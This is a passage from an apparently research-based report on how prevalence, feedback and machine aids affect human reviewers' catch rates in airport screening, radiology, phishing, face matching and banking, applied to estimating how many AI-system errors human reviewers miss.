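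Most participants in the visual search experiments were untrained, so they might have missed rare targets because they were beginners. In 2013 Wolfe and others tested 125 newly trained US airport officers on simulated bags. The officers found a larger share of the threats when half of the bags contained one than when 5% or fewer did. But they received feedback only when threats were frequent, so rarity may not account for the whole difference.

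Ann Speed and her team at Sandia have run seven studies of X-ray screening with more than 1,000 officers at ten airports. They put simulators at real checkpoints, with the usual noise, to copy working conditions, and used X-ray images of mock passenger bags. In See, Drury and colleagues' paper, Speed reports that differences between officers often had a much larger effect than anything the researchers varied. An estimate of how often a team of reviewers catches AI errors could therefore be wrong because of who is on duty, even if it correctly accounts for how rare the errors are.

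Differences between people are also large in the laboratory. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier experiment in which three of 40 people found none of the rare targets and eight found all of them. In the paper's own experiment, 141 students searched for a letter that was present in 10% or 50% of pictures. Five measures, including memory, attention and introversion, together explained more than half of the variation in how well they found rare targets. The best predictor was how well they did when targets were common, with a correlation of 0.67.

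That result suggests giving prospective reviewers a short test. Speed's team gave airport officers similar tests, including letter searches, mental rotation and general intelligence, but no test or group of tests explained more than 4% of the variation in accuracy. Students who volunteer for an experiment may differ from one another in ways that trained officers don't. The tests were also closer to the students' task than to searching luggage. An organisation would do better to test reviewers on its own AI system's output than on general puzzles.

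### The 95% failure rate

In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers got mock explosives or banned weapons through US airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, or about 95%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites this figure as a miss rate for baggage screeners and suggests that the rarity of such items may help explain it.

The checkpoint tests can't show that screeners miss weapons because weapons are rare. Testers try to hide things well, and nobody repeated the tests at a checkpoint where weapons were common. The result also covers the whole checkpoint, where a tester may carry something on the body that no baggage screener would see.

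A rough calculation suggests that a stricter criterion for stopping a bag could explain only part of the 95% miss rate. The beginners in Ishibashi and colleagues' luggage task had a d′ of 3.6. To miss 95% of weapons with that d′, they would have had to stop fewer than one harmless bag in ten million. Real screeners stop many more than that. Either the hidden items were much harder to recognise than the weapons in the experiment, or the officers never looked at them properly. The miss rate is a reason to worry about clever concealment, but it doesn't indicate how many ordinary AI mistakes a reviewer will miss.

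Airports can get better evidence of how often screeners catch weapons by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags, because they then know how many images there were to find.

### What carries over to AI review

Like the inspector, the clerk checks long runs of acceptable items under pressure to keep up, so the studies of working speed apply fairly directly to the clerk.

It is less clear how much the catch rate falls over a long shift. Embrey cites researchers who said in 1969 that nobody had shown such a decline in industry. In a 1971 experiment, the same people got worse over time at a laboratory monitoring task but not at a realistic inspection task, and their comments suggested that they cared more about the inspection task. But when people inspected circuit boards in another simulation, their performance declined over 70 minutes in a fairly quiet room. In their paper, See,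 Drury and colleagues repeat a recommendation to limit continuous inspection to two hours, which is a sensible precaution for AI review too.

Factory inspectors usually know what kinds of defect to look for, which makes them better at the job. When Sheehan and Drury told people inspecting steel hooks which defect to expect, the inspectors' d′ rose. Belbin describes a firm where many customer complaints concerned defects that nobody had told the inspector to look for. Reviewers of AI output often don't know which errors to look for either, because a system that has so far made only arithmetic mistakes may later invent a source.

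Inspectors can catch some types of defect far more often than others, even when the possible defects are known in advance. In preliminary results for a part called a rolled foil tab, See found that accuracy ranged from about 10% to 90% depending on the type of defect. Inspectors spent an average of one minute on each tab.

A machine that cuts parts to the wrong length may keep doing so until someone repairs it, which gives inspectors time to learn the fault. An AI update can change both the number and the kind of errors overnight. In Embrey's laboratory experiments, people adjusted their criterion appropriately when the defect rate changed between sessions, provided they got feedback, but they needed a warning when it changed during a session. A clerk who gets neither feedback nor a warning may keep using a criterion suited to the old system.

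Factories can also give inspectors a ruler, a written tolerance or a sample of an acceptable product. These standards only work if every inspector has them. In one group of fabric inspectors, some rejected 53% of the cloth and others 13%, because some did not know that the specification allowed a tolerance of three millimetres. The payments clerk has a similar standard, because the invoice shows whether a sum is right. Someone who checks whether an AI summary is fair to a long report has no such standard, so their catch rate is hard to compare with a factory inspector's.

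## Comparing with medical screening

Radiologists screening for breast cancer look for something about as rare as a good AI system's errors. North American screening programmes can expect three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. That is far below the defect rates in the factory comparisons. Biopsies and later scans also show which women had cancer, so researchers know which scans the radiologist should have flagged.

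### The same mammograms in two settings

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested radiologists at a large academic hospital during their normal work. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms (breast X-rays) with fictitious names into the hospital's screening work. Fifty showed a cancer, and the other 50 came from women with no sign of one for at least two more years. Fourteen radiologists had agreed to take part, and each added mammogram went to only one of them. The additions raised the share of the radiologists' cases that had cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%.

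Nine months after that phase ended, six of the radiologists each read all 100 mammograms in a session of about three hours. This time they knew they were in a study, and half of the cases showed cancer.

The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in their normal work and 12% of the same cancers in the test session. They flagged 20% of the healthy cases in normal work and 27% in the test, a difference that could be due to chance.

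In the test session, at least one of the six readers found each of the 15 cancers missed in normal work, and all six found the same seven. The radiologist who chose the cases had rated their difficulty, but these ratings were a poor guide to which cancers the readers would find. Six of the seven cancers that everyone found had one of the two highest difficulty ratings, compared with three of the other eight. These are small numbers, but they suggest that an expert's opinion of which AI errors are hard to spot may not predict which ones reviewers miss.

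If 1% of 10,000 mammograms showed cancer, a hospital that relied on the miss rate from the test session would expect its radiologists to miss 12 of the 100 cancers. At the miss rate from normal work, they would miss 30. The estimate of 30 is uncertain because it is based on 15 misses among only 50 cancers, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere between 19% and 44%.

*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* suggests that rarity might cause about half of misses in screening. This estimate assumes that rarity explains nearly all of the difference between the two settings.

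### Why it helps to reuse the same cases

A simpler study would compare a clinic that sees many cancers with one that sees few, but the clinics would differ in other ways too. *How one block of trials influences the next* points out that cancer might be present in 0.5% of screening images, and is much more common among images sent to a radiologist because an earlier screening looked suspicious. The cancers in the second group are probably easier to see. The two clinics would also have different radiologists and equipment, and neither would know about all the cancers it had missed.

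When the same cancers appear in a setting where cancer is rare and in one where it is common, differences between the cancers can't explain a difference in the catch rate. To isolate the effect of rarity, a company would have to give its reviewers the same wrong drafts twice, once among many correct drafts and once among few.

Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the difference might not be due to rarity, because the radiologists were treating patients in one setting and taking part in an experiment in the other. They argue that motivation can't explain the higher miss rate in the clinic, since radiologists should try harder when they think the patient is real. That seems right, but interruptions or a heavy workload could also have raised the miss rate there.

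The researchers could not have avoided this problem, because radiologists would notice if half of a clinic's screening patients suddenly had cancer, and no radiologist has time to read thousands of healthy mammograms in a laboratory.

David Gur and his colleagues made a similar comparison and got a different result. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had read in the clinic, mixed with others they had not seen, in a set where the share of cancers had been raised. The radiologists performed better on average, and differed less from one another, in the clinic than in the laboratory. This makes it less likely that Evans's radiologists missed fewer cancers in the test session simply because people perform better in laboratories.

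The clinic result is also evidence against rarity doing much harm, since cancers were rarer there. But both results can be correct, because overall performance depends on false alarms as well as misses and so can improve while the catch rate falls. The comparison may also make radiologists' performance in the clinic look better than it was, because researchers could not have counted missed cancers that nobody ever found.

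### Cervical smears

Evans and colleagues also cite evidence from cytologists, who look for abnormal cells in cervical smears. Groups of cytologists in Boston and South Wales judged photographs of cells. Half of the photographs showed an abnormality in one condition, and only 2% or 5% did in the other. The South Wales group also had to mark where the abnormality was. Both conditions were experimental, so a difference between clinic and laboratory can't explain the results.

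| Experts | Missed when half the cases were abnormal | Missed when few were |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists reading mammograms | 12% | 30% |
| Cytologists in Boston | 17% | 30% |
| Cytologists in South Wales | 27% | 42% |

In both groups of cytologists, the miss rate rose by 13 to 15 percentage points when abnormalities became rare. The two groups saw different photographs, so their miss rates can't be compared with each other.

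In all three rows, the experts' miss rate rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.5, while abnormalities became at least ten times rarer. The experts therefore still missed far fewer abnormalities per 10,000 cases.

Vaccination against HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancers, should make serious abnormalities rarer for cytologists, much as upgrading an AI should make its errors rarer for reviewers. If cytologists respond as they did in the experiment, the number of abnormalities they miss will fall, but by a smaller proportion than the total.

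### Studies that found little effect

Gur and colleagues had earlier looked for a prevalence effect in chest X-rays and found none. Fourteen readers rated how confident they were that each film showed a particular abnormality, such as a nodule or a collapsed lung. The share of films with a nodule ranged from 2% to 21%.

The researchers measured performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen film with the abnormality gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen film without it. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% means the reader rated every abnormal film above every normal one. The AUC did not change significantly as abnormalities became rarer.

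They later reanalysed the ratings in *The Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment* and found that the readers had changed their behaviour after all. When the share of films with a nodule fell from 21% to 2%, the average rating rose from 52.6 to 57.6 for films with a nodule and from 15.4 to 20.1 for films without one. The gap between the two groups stayed at about 37 points.

Evans and colleagues correctly cite this reanalysis as consistent with a shift in the criterion, but the shift went in the opposite direction from the one in their own study. Ratings were higher when nodules were rare, so recalling every patient rated above a fixed number would have produced more catches and more false alarms.

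There are at least two possible explanations. The readers may have compared each film with the others they had seen, as the people in Levari's experiments may have done with coloured dots, so a doubtful film looked worse among healthy ones. Or they may have used the rating scale differently, since a rating has no consequences, without being any more willing to call a patient back for more tests.

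Radiologists' expectations alone also seem to have little effect on AUC. In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, Reed, Ryan and colleagues had 22 experienced radiologists read the same 30 chest X-rays, half of them abnormal. They told different groups to expect 9, 15 or 22 nodules, or gave them no number. According to Health Imaging's *Radiology*, a news report on the study, overall AUC did not differ significantly. But the lowest number given was 9 in 30, so none of the radiologists had reason to think nodules were rare.

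Egglin and Feinstein (1996) got a result closer to Evans's. They showed radiologists the same pulmonary arteriograms (X-rays used to find blood clots in the lungs) mixed with other films in which clots were either common or less common. The radiologists were less likely to report a clot in these films when fewer of the others showed one. Egglin and Feinstein called this context bias.

For a long time, there was little evidence. *Systematic review* (2012), which covered research on medical imaging up to March 2010, found only three studies of prevalence. In two of them, prevalence was far below the levels that researchers often use when they test how accurately people read scans.

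### How the catch rate can fall while AUC stays the same

AUC depends on how a reader ranks the cases, not on where the reader sets the threshold for flagging one. If the reader becomes more reluctant to flag cases, the catch rate falls, but the ranking and the AUC stay the same.

The ideal reviewer with a d′ of 2, who weighs misses and false alarms equally, catches 84% of errors when the error rate is 50% but only 10% when it is 1%. The reviewer's AUC is 92% at both rates. A researcher who measured only AUC would correctly report that prevalence had no effect on it, even though the reviewer would miss nine out of ten errors at the 1% rate.

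Measuring how many errors get through therefore requires the catch rate itself, as in the factory studies, not AUC or d′. AUC is still useful for choosing a remedy. If reviewers have a high AUC but a low catch rate, lowering their cutoff for flagging an error would catch many of the ones they miss, but also cause more false alarms.

The word "sensitivity" can also mislead readers of this research, because doctors use it for the catch rate and psychologists usually use it for d′. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, participants in a simulated breast screening task found more of the targets when extra ones were inserted. But their false alarms nearly tripled in one experiment, so they were no better at telling targets from non-targets, which is what d′ measures. The paper's full title uses the psychologists' meaning when it says that inserting extra targets "does not improve sensitivity".

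### How far the radiologists' criterion moved

Evans's results don't perfectly fit a change of criterion alone. The miss and false alarm rates give a d′ of about 1.8 in the test session and 1.4 in normal work. If only the criterion had moved, the radiologists would have flagged about 10% of the healthy cases in normal work, but they flagged 20%. With 50 healthy cases, that is ten false alarms instead of five, which could be chance. The radiologists might also have searched less thoroughly in the clinic, which would have lowered d′.

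The radiologists' catch rate also fell much less than signal detection theory would predict for an ideal reader. If they had kept the same d′ and the same weighting of misses against false alarms as in the test session, adjusting fully from a prevalence of 50% to 1% would have cut their catch rate from 88% to about 8%. Instead, they caught 70% of the cancers.

Perhaps they gave more weight to a miss when they believed a real patient would suffer from it, or perhaps they adjusted too little, as people did in many experiments. Either way, if we start from a test in which half of the items are wrong and use only the formula to forecast how skilled reviewers will perform, the forecast could be far too pessimistic.

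### What professionals do with and without feedback

Radiologists in a screening clinic rarely learn straight away whether they were right. In the coloured-dot experiments, people without feedback did not become stricter when targets became rare, so it may seem odd that the radiologists missed more cancers when cancers were rare.

Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) suggest an explanation in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*. Radiologists already know from training and experience that few women in a screening programme have cancer, whereas the participants in the dot experiments had no such knowledge.

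One experiment tested 21 medical professionals, mostly laboratory technologists, on pictures of white blood cells. They saw each picture for two seconds and had to say whether the cell was a blast cell, an abnormal cell that is often a sign of leukaemia. Nobody told them how common blast cells would be, and after 120 pictures the share of blast cells dropped from 50% to 20%.

The professionals became stricter after the drop when they got feedback after every answer, but their criterion hardly moved without feedback. Their d′ did not fall in either condition. A group of 25 novices showed the same pattern, but with feedback their criterion shifted further than the professionals'. Even professionals who reviewed more than 1,000 blood smears a year became stricter with feedback, as did those who reviewed fewer than 500.

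The professionals who started without feedback were already reluctant to identify blast cells, even though half of the first pictures showed them. Novices who started without feedback were not. Lyu and colleagues think the professionals may have brought the habit from workplaces where blast cells are rare, but the researchers didn't know how common the cells were in the participants' laboratories.

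If the same is true of people who review AI output, the effect of an upgrade could depend on what they know. Reviewers who get no feedback and hear nothing about the new error rate might keep their old criterion for some time, and their catch rate would not fall. If the company announces that the new system is 99% accurate, they might immediately become stricter about what they count as an error. In an earlier experiment that Lyu and colleagues describe, both novices and experts became stricter about what they counted as a target when researchers told them before each block of pictures that targets would be rare.

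Not every experiment with such announcements has found this. In one that Lyu and colleagues also describe, Littlefair and others gave three groups of radiologists different information about how common abnormalities were in the same chest X-rays. The information affected how often the radiologists raised false alarms, but it did not significantly change the share of abnormalities they caught.

### Findings nobody was looking for

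Expertise also gives limited protection against kinds of error that reviewers don't expect. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules, which are small, round and white. The researchers had placed a picture of a black gorilla in one scan, and only four radiologists reported it.

Finding one problem can also cause a reader to miss another. Radiologists call this "satisfaction of search", though experiments have shown that people don't always stop looking after the first find. Sometimes they keep looking but pay more attention to targets that resemble the first. A payments clerk who spots a wrong sum might likewise overlook a wrong account number in the same draft. If the clerk sends the draft back, the company will count it as a catch, but the money will still go to the wrong account if somebody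 corrects only the sum. The catch rate per draft can therefore be higher than the catch rate per error.

### Cancers the software failed to mark

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks places on a scan that might be cancer. The closest medical parallel to a rare machine error is a cancer that the software leaves unmarked. The radiologist then has to find it without help, much as a clerk has to catch an error in an AI system's draft without any warning.

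Kunar and others (2017) had volunteers look for cancers in mammograms using software that marked possible cancers. Volunteers were more likely to find a cancer when the software marked it correctly, but when the software failed to mark one, they were more likely to miss it than if they had worked without the software.

In experiments where half of the images contained a target, people tended to miss the targets that the software left unmarked. *Worse in Real Life* (Drew, Guthrie and Reback, 2020) then tested whether this effect is larger when targets are rare, using eye tracking and an artificial search task modelled on breast screening. It found that the effect was larger. The effect did not appear with an interactive version of the software, which gave its assessment of a spot only when asked.

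So rarity and reliance on the machine can add to each other. Neither set of experiments used practising radiologists, so the effect may be larger or smaller in a clinic. The mammograms in Evans's study also had CAD marks, but the overall miss rates of 30% and 12% don't separate the cancers the software marked from any it missed.

That separation matters a lot to anyone using a figure from this research. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 scans show cancer and the software marks 80 of them. A radiologist working alone catches 75% of the cancers, whether or not the software would have marked them. With the software, the radiologist catches 95% of the marked cancers and 50% of the unmarked ones.

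| | Cancers | Caught without software | Caught with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by the software | 80 | 60 | 76 |
| Not marked | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| All | 100 | 75 | 86 |

The hospital is right to use the software, because it raises the number of cancers caught from 75 to 86. But the radiologist catches only 50% of the cancers that the software misses. That 50%, rather than the 86%, is the figure to compare with the payments clerk's catch rate, because both count only the cases that the machine got wrong.

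Cancer is present in 1% of these scans, but only 0.2% contain a cancer that the software didn't mark. If better software marked 95 of the 100 cancers, a radiologist would see an unmarked one only once in 2,000 scans.

Researchers can't tell from hospital records alone how much of the difference in detection rates between marked and unmarked cancers is due to reliance on the software, because the cancers that software misses may also be harder for people to see. In an experiment, they can account for this by choosing at random which targets to leave unmarked, or by having other people look for the same targets without the software.

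## Comparing with finance, fraud and identity checks

Public records from finance are little help in estimating the payments clerk's catch rate. Banks have long required a second person to approve payments, but the court rulings, regulators' notices and news reports that describe errors this person missed seldom show how many the person stopped. If the public hears about one wrong payment from a bank in a year, the approvers may have stopped the other 999 out of 1,000, a catch rate of 99.9%, or they may have missed the only one there was, a catch rate of zero.

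An incident can show how a reviewer missed an error, but researchers have to control the number of errors to measure how often reviewers miss them and whether rarity makes misses more likely. The experiments of this kind closest to payment fraud use phishing emails and false identities.

### Phishing emails

Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, gave each person 300 emails in a simulated office task, of which 1%, 5% or 20% (3, 15 or 60 emails) were cyberattacks. The attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Accuracy fell with the logarithm of the attack rate, as it did for rare items in the Airport Scanner game.

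As automatic filters remove more attacks, the people behind the filters become more likely to miss the attacks that remain. Sawyer and Hancock call this the "prevalence paradox". They even consider using it as a weapon, by making attacks rare on purpose so that an adversary's staff are more likely to miss them.

The paradox is about the share of attacks that people miss, and better filters can still reduce the number that succeed. Among 10,000 emails, 2,000 would be attacks at the 20% rate and 100 at the 1% rate. Even if people missed all 100 at the lower rate, more attacks would succeed at the higher rate if people missed more than 5% of the 2,000.

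People are seldom very good at spotting phishing. In *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, participants trashed 66% of phishing emails, kept 26% and sought more information about the rest. They also trashed 22% of genuine emails, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.2. Participants who did better on the phishing emails tended to do worse on the genuine ones, so their results probably differed partly because some were more suspicious than others.

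Later experiments give mixed support for an effect of rarity. In a master's thesis, *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, Wei (2023) tried to replicate the earlier findings using real emails, and more of them. Phishing made up 1%, 3%, 5% or 20% of the emails, and the miss rate, criterion and d′ did not differ significantly between the groups. That doesn't rule out a moderate effect, because estimates of the miss rate are very rough when people see very few phishing emails.

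Sarno and Neider (2021), in *So Many Phish, So Little Time*, found that rarer phishing could lower d′, a measure of the ability to tell phishing from legitimate email, so a stricter criterion may not be the whole explanation. But participants in all three experiments detected phishing at close to chance levels, though they felt confident and rated the task as easy. They had little ability to lose, so the results are a poor guide to how well a clerk can check a sum against an invoice.

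Fraud, unlike ordinary AI mistakes, also involves someone trying to deceive the reviewer. A fraudster can copy a supplier's letterhead or wait until the reviewer is busy. An AI system's errors may look convincing too, but usually nobody designed them to get past the reviewer.

### Faces that don't match the document

Bank clerks opening accounts, like border officers, may have to decide whether someone is the person in a passport photo. Most people are, so impostors are rare targets.

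Papesh and Goldinger (2014), in *Infrequent identity mismatches are frequently undetected*, showed people pairs of photographs taken about a year and a half apart on average. Either 10% or 50% of the pairs showed two different people. According to *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024), participants missed nearly 50% of the mismatches when 10% of the pairs were mismatched, and 25% when half were. *Low prevalence match and mismatch detection in simultaneous face matching* (Davis) describes the same research as showing that errors rose from 20% to 45%.

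People checking 10,000 pairs would accept 1,250 impostors if half the pairs were mismatches and about 500 if a tenth were, based on Mueller and colleagues' figures. A fivefold drop in impostors would therefore reduce the number accepted by a factor of only 2.5.

The higher miss rate persisted when Papesh and Goldinger let people correct their answers, made them confirm how certain they were, or allowed them a second look. A correction key had helped in Fleck and Mitroff's simple search task, where many misses were slips. But someone who thinks two faces belong to the same person has no reason to change the answer. If AI errors look plausible to the payments clerk, an "are you sure?" message probably won't help much either.

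Davis lists two face-matching studies that did not find this effect, including one in which only 2% of the pairs were mismatches.

The difficulty of the comparison may explain part of the disagreement. *When experience does not promote expertise* (Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson, 2021) describes the group's earlier experiments, published as *You shall not pass*, in which the effect grew when the two photos of a person were taken further apart in time. Signal detection theory predicts a similar pattern, because a reviewer with a low d′ loses more of their catch rate as targets become rare. Performance feedback made the effect worse, as it did in many of the visual search experiments.

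### Security staff and bouncers

Weatherford and colleagues tested whether security staff had learned to resist the effect. Participants judged 100 pairs, of which 10%, 50% or 90% were mismatches. In the first experiment, 24 people with at least a year's experience of checking IDs showed the same pattern as 54 people without it.

In the second experiment, about 700 participants compared a passport photo with a video of a person turning their head. Bouncers and bartenders did no better than border officers, police and guards, although the researchers had expected them to because they probably see more fake IDs at work. Neither group reliably outperformed people with no such job. A third experiment, with 1,462 participants, added questions about training and years of service and again found no advantage.

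The professionals were recruited through an online panel that relied on their own descriptions of their jobs, and their mistakes in the experiment had no real consequences. They may be more careful at work. Still, the results give reason not to assume that an experienced payments clerk will be immune to the same effect.

People's d′ was also lower at 10% prevalence than at 50% in the first two experiments, whereas the pooled visual search studies showed almost no change. Part of the drop in the experiments may come from the correction for perfect scores, which lowers d′ more when there are ten mismatches to catch than when there are fifty.

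Professionals make many errors in face matching even when mismatches aren't rare. In *Passport officers' errors in face matching*, White, Kemp and Jenkins (2014) had passport officers compare photos with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the "fraudulent" photos, and they did no better than students when the two groups were compared. In *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) note that individual officers in that research ranged from 57% to 95% correct.

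### Adding a machine's verdict

Mueller and colleagues tested how well people match faces with the help of automated face recognition when mismatches are rare. They showed Londoners 160 pairs of faces, of which 16 (10%) were mismatches. Participants judged each pair first on their own and then again after seeing the system's output. The researchers told them beforehand that about 10% of the pairs would be mismatches and that the system had been more than 99.9% accurate in earlier tests.

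One group of 54 people saw a similarity score between 0 and 1, with 0.5 as the threshold for a match. Another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch". The system improved d′ by a similar amount in both groups. Nobody scored 100%, even though the system was right about all 160 pairs and participants could have copied its answers. They often overruled it, and how much they said they trusted AI did not predict how much the system helped them.

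The people who saw only the verdict were more inclined to answer "match" and so missed more of the impostors. This bias appeared within the first 40 pairs, even in answers they gave before seeing the verdict on a pair. The verdict also shifted their confidence by about the same amount on every pair, even when the system had nearly given the opposite answer. The people who saw scores changed their minds less when the score was near the threshold.

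Mueller and colleagues therefore recommend always showing the score. In their third experiment, 111 people judged the same faces without hearing of any system, and their criterion did not differ significantly from that of the verdict-only group. The bare verdict may therefore have done little to create the bias, which people could have acquired just from seeing so many matching faces. If so, the scores helped by reducing a bias that people already had.

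Because the system made no errors, the experiment measures how well people find rare impostors with a machine's help but can't show how often they catch the machine's errors. If the system is good, its errors are much rarer than impostors.

Carragher and Hancock mention that the EU's border agency requires automated passport gates to accept fewer than 0.1% of mismatches and reject fewer than 5% of genuine travellers. Suppose a million people pass through gates operating exactly at those limits, and 1,000 of them carry someone else's passport. The gates would accept one impostor and refer the other 999 to an officer, along with about 50,000 genuine travellers. About 2% of the people referred would be impostors. A supervisor watching the people the gates let through would have a job closer to the payments clerk's, with one error to find among some 950,000 travellers. None of these experiments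 tested an error rate nearly that low.

### When the face recognition was wrong

In Carragher and Hancock's first experiment, 53 people judged 84 pairs of faces on their own and then another 84 with a simulated system that was wrong about two of them. Half the pairs were mismatches, so impostors were common, but the system's error rate was only 2.4%. The researchers told participants how accurate the system was and asked them to correct it when they thought it was wrong.

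Participants' accuracy rose from 75% to 83% with the system's help. But when the system wrongly labelled two different people as the same person, participants were right about 15 percentage points less often than people who had judged those faces without help. Among people who got no help in either half of the experiment, accuracy on the same pairs fell by only about three points. When the system wrongly labelled two photos of one person as different people, accuracy fell by five points with its help and rose by five points without it. The system mislabelled only four pairs of faces in the whole experiment, so these figures are rough.

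The comparison also shows how much harm false alarms can do when a machine is seldom wrong. The system alone would have made two mistakes in 84 decisions. The people overseeing it made about 14, so they must have overturned at least 12 correct decisions on average. On these results, an organisation that cared only about total mistakes would have done better without the reviewers.

In another experiment, Carragher and Hancock used a system that was 90.5% accurate and, for one group, made its errors on the pairs that people found easiest. Unaided people got these pairs right more than 89% of the time, but participants using the system still often failed to correct it. Testing the clerk without the AI's answers could therefore overestimate how many of the AI's errors the clerk will catch.

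The researchers did not vary how often a highly accurate system erred while keeping its errors equally difficult, so their experiments can't separate the effect of rarity from that of seeing the machine's answer. Mueller and colleagues point to a study by Fysh and Bindemann in which mismatches were rare and some labels were wrong. But its fictitious system was right on only 60% of the pairs, wrong on 20% and undecided on the rest, so its errors were common.

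### Auditors

Auditors are another natural comparison because they look for misstatements in accounts that are mostly correct. But none of the experiments described here tested auditors while varying how common misstatements were, and face-matching results can't be used to estimate how often auditors miss rare ones.

An audit also differs from the clerk's review because auditors usually test a sample. If they check 5% of a company's invoices at random and recognise every error they see, they will find only about 5% of the wrong invoices. Auditors accept this low catch rate because they mainly want to know whether the accounts as a whole are reliable. Someone borrowing a figure from auditing would need to separate the errors auditors examined and missed from those they never selected.

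### Three failures at Citi

In August 2020, Citibank meant to send about $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. It sent them nearly $900 million instead. Judge Jesse Furman's 2021 ruling describes how this happened. One person entered the payment, another checked it and a third approved it. To keep the loan's principal inside the bank, they had to fill in three fields on the screen, but all three people believed that one was enough. (An appeals court later overturned the ruling, which had let the lenders keep the money.)

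The approver saw a screen that matched his understanding of the procedure. The software warned that money would leave the bank, but it did not give the amount, and the interest was supposed to leave the bank anyway. The case shows that extra reviewers add little protection when they all share a false belief. It doesn't show that rarity was to blame, because the three might have made the same mistake even if such errors were common.

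The error in the second failure was much easier to see. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Citi had credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280 in April 2024. The employee who entered the payment and the one who checked it both missed the mistake. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's balances 90 minutes after the payment posted, and Citi reversed the credit before any money left the bank.

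Hardly anyone who read that figure and thought about it would have found it plausible. A stricter criterion for flagging errors probably doesn't explain the approval, because even a reluctant reviewer should object to evidence that strong. The checker may not have looked at the amount, or may have approved it out of habit. Long experience of correct payments could encourage both, but so could a badly designed screen or time pressure.

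The newspaper also reported that Citi had ten near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024, down from 13 the year before. These were wrong payments that the bank processed and then recovered. Even this count is not enough to calculate the approvers' catch rate, because it leaves out the wrong payments they stopped.

In May 2022, a Citi trader in London who wanted to sell $58 million of shares mistakenly created an order for $444 billion. The bank's systems blocked part of it, but the trader sold $1.4 billion of shares before cancelling the rest. UK regulators fined Citi £61.6 million in 2024. They found that the trader had overridden a pop-up that contained 711 warnings but showed only the first 18 lines without scrolling.

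Here the machine had flagged the problem, so the trader was like an analyst reviewing alerts. Someone who has dismissed many harmless warnings may dismiss a serious one, and a list of 711 warnings is hard to read anyway. To calculate a catch rate, the bank would need to know how often its traders cancelled mistaken orders after seeing such a pop-up. To attribute missed errors to rarity, it would also need to show that traders cancelled a larger share of mistaken orders when such orders were more common.

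## Checking the estimate against studies of people reviewing AI

In most of the experiments described so far, people worked without a machine's answer. Researchers have also tested people reviewing AI output, but most of these studies used a single error rate, so they can't show whether people catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rarer. Testing that requires varying how often the AI is wrong while keeping its errors equally hard to spot.

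### An AI that marks letters

Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) used a simulated AI in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*. People recruited online looked at images of ten shapes on a cloudy background and said whether one of them was a perfect T. The other shapes looked like Ts with the crossbar off centre. A blue box marked the shape the AI had supposedly identified as a T, and no box meant it had supposedly found none. The researchers made up the AI's answers, so they could choose how often it was wrong and place its errors on images that were no harder than the rest.

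In the main experiment, 208 people each judged 120 images, of which 60% contained a T. The AI's accuracy was 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% or 95%, depending on the group. Participants knew that the AI could be wrong, but nobody told them whether their own answers were right.

The AI made some errors that were easy to check and some that were hard. When it drew a false box in an image without a T, people only had to look at the shape in the box. When it missed a T, they had to search the whole image. (Sometimes it also boxed the wrong shape when there was a T elsewhere. Anyone who trusted the box would still have correctly answered that the image contained a T, so these errors say little about checking.)

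| AI accuracy | False boxes caught | Missed Ts caught | False boxes that escape per 10,000 images | Missed Ts that escape per 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 94% | 66% | 60 | 340 |
| 80% | 97% | 67% | 20 | 220 |
| 90% | 89% | 52% | 37 | 160 |

As the AI's accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, it made a third as many errors of each kind, but the number of missed Ts that got past people fell only by about half. Between 80% and 90%, the number of false boxes that got past people rose. The better system may have caused this rise, but it could easily be chance, because each group had about 35 people and each person saw only four false boxes at 90% accuracy.

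People also caught significantly fewer false boxes when the AI was 95% accurate than when it was 50% accurate. Matzen and colleagues attribute this to complacency, since checking a false box takes only a glance. They saw little or no decline for missed Ts, which people often overlooked at every level of accuracy. The drop from 67% to 52% in the table is about as large as chance might produce.

In a separate experiment without the AI, people found about 74% of the Ts. People with the AI's help found fewer than 70% of the Ts it had failed to mark, whatever its accuracy, even though they had better records as online workers. The lack of a mark seems to have discouraged people from looking, as it seems to with cancers that detection software fails to mark.

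We can use these results to test the signal detection forecast. Suppose people wrongly rejected 1.2% of the AI's correct answers at every level of accuracy, as they did when the AI was 50% accurate. Starting from the catch rates at 70% accuracy, the formula predicts that people would catch 89% of false boxes and 47% of missed Ts at 90% accuracy. They actually caught 89% and 52%. At 80% accuracy, it predicts 92% and 59%, but people caught 97% and 67%. The forecast was close for the change from 70% to 90% accuracy, but it predicted a decline at 80% that did not appear.

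At the end, participants estimated how accurate the AI had been. Among those who used the 50% accurate version, people who overestimated its accuracy answered correctly on 67% of the images it got wrong, compared with 85% for those who estimated correctly. This fits Lijo's prediction that people who overestimate a system will check too little. But checking less could also lead people to overestimate the AI, because they would notice fewer of its errors.

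### Results that point both ways

Matzen and colleagues ran three more experiments with about 1,200 people in total, and the results were less consistent. The main experiment had used only workers with a "master" qualification, which Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform gives to people with a record of good work. The later experiments also admitted workers without it, who caught far fewer errors.

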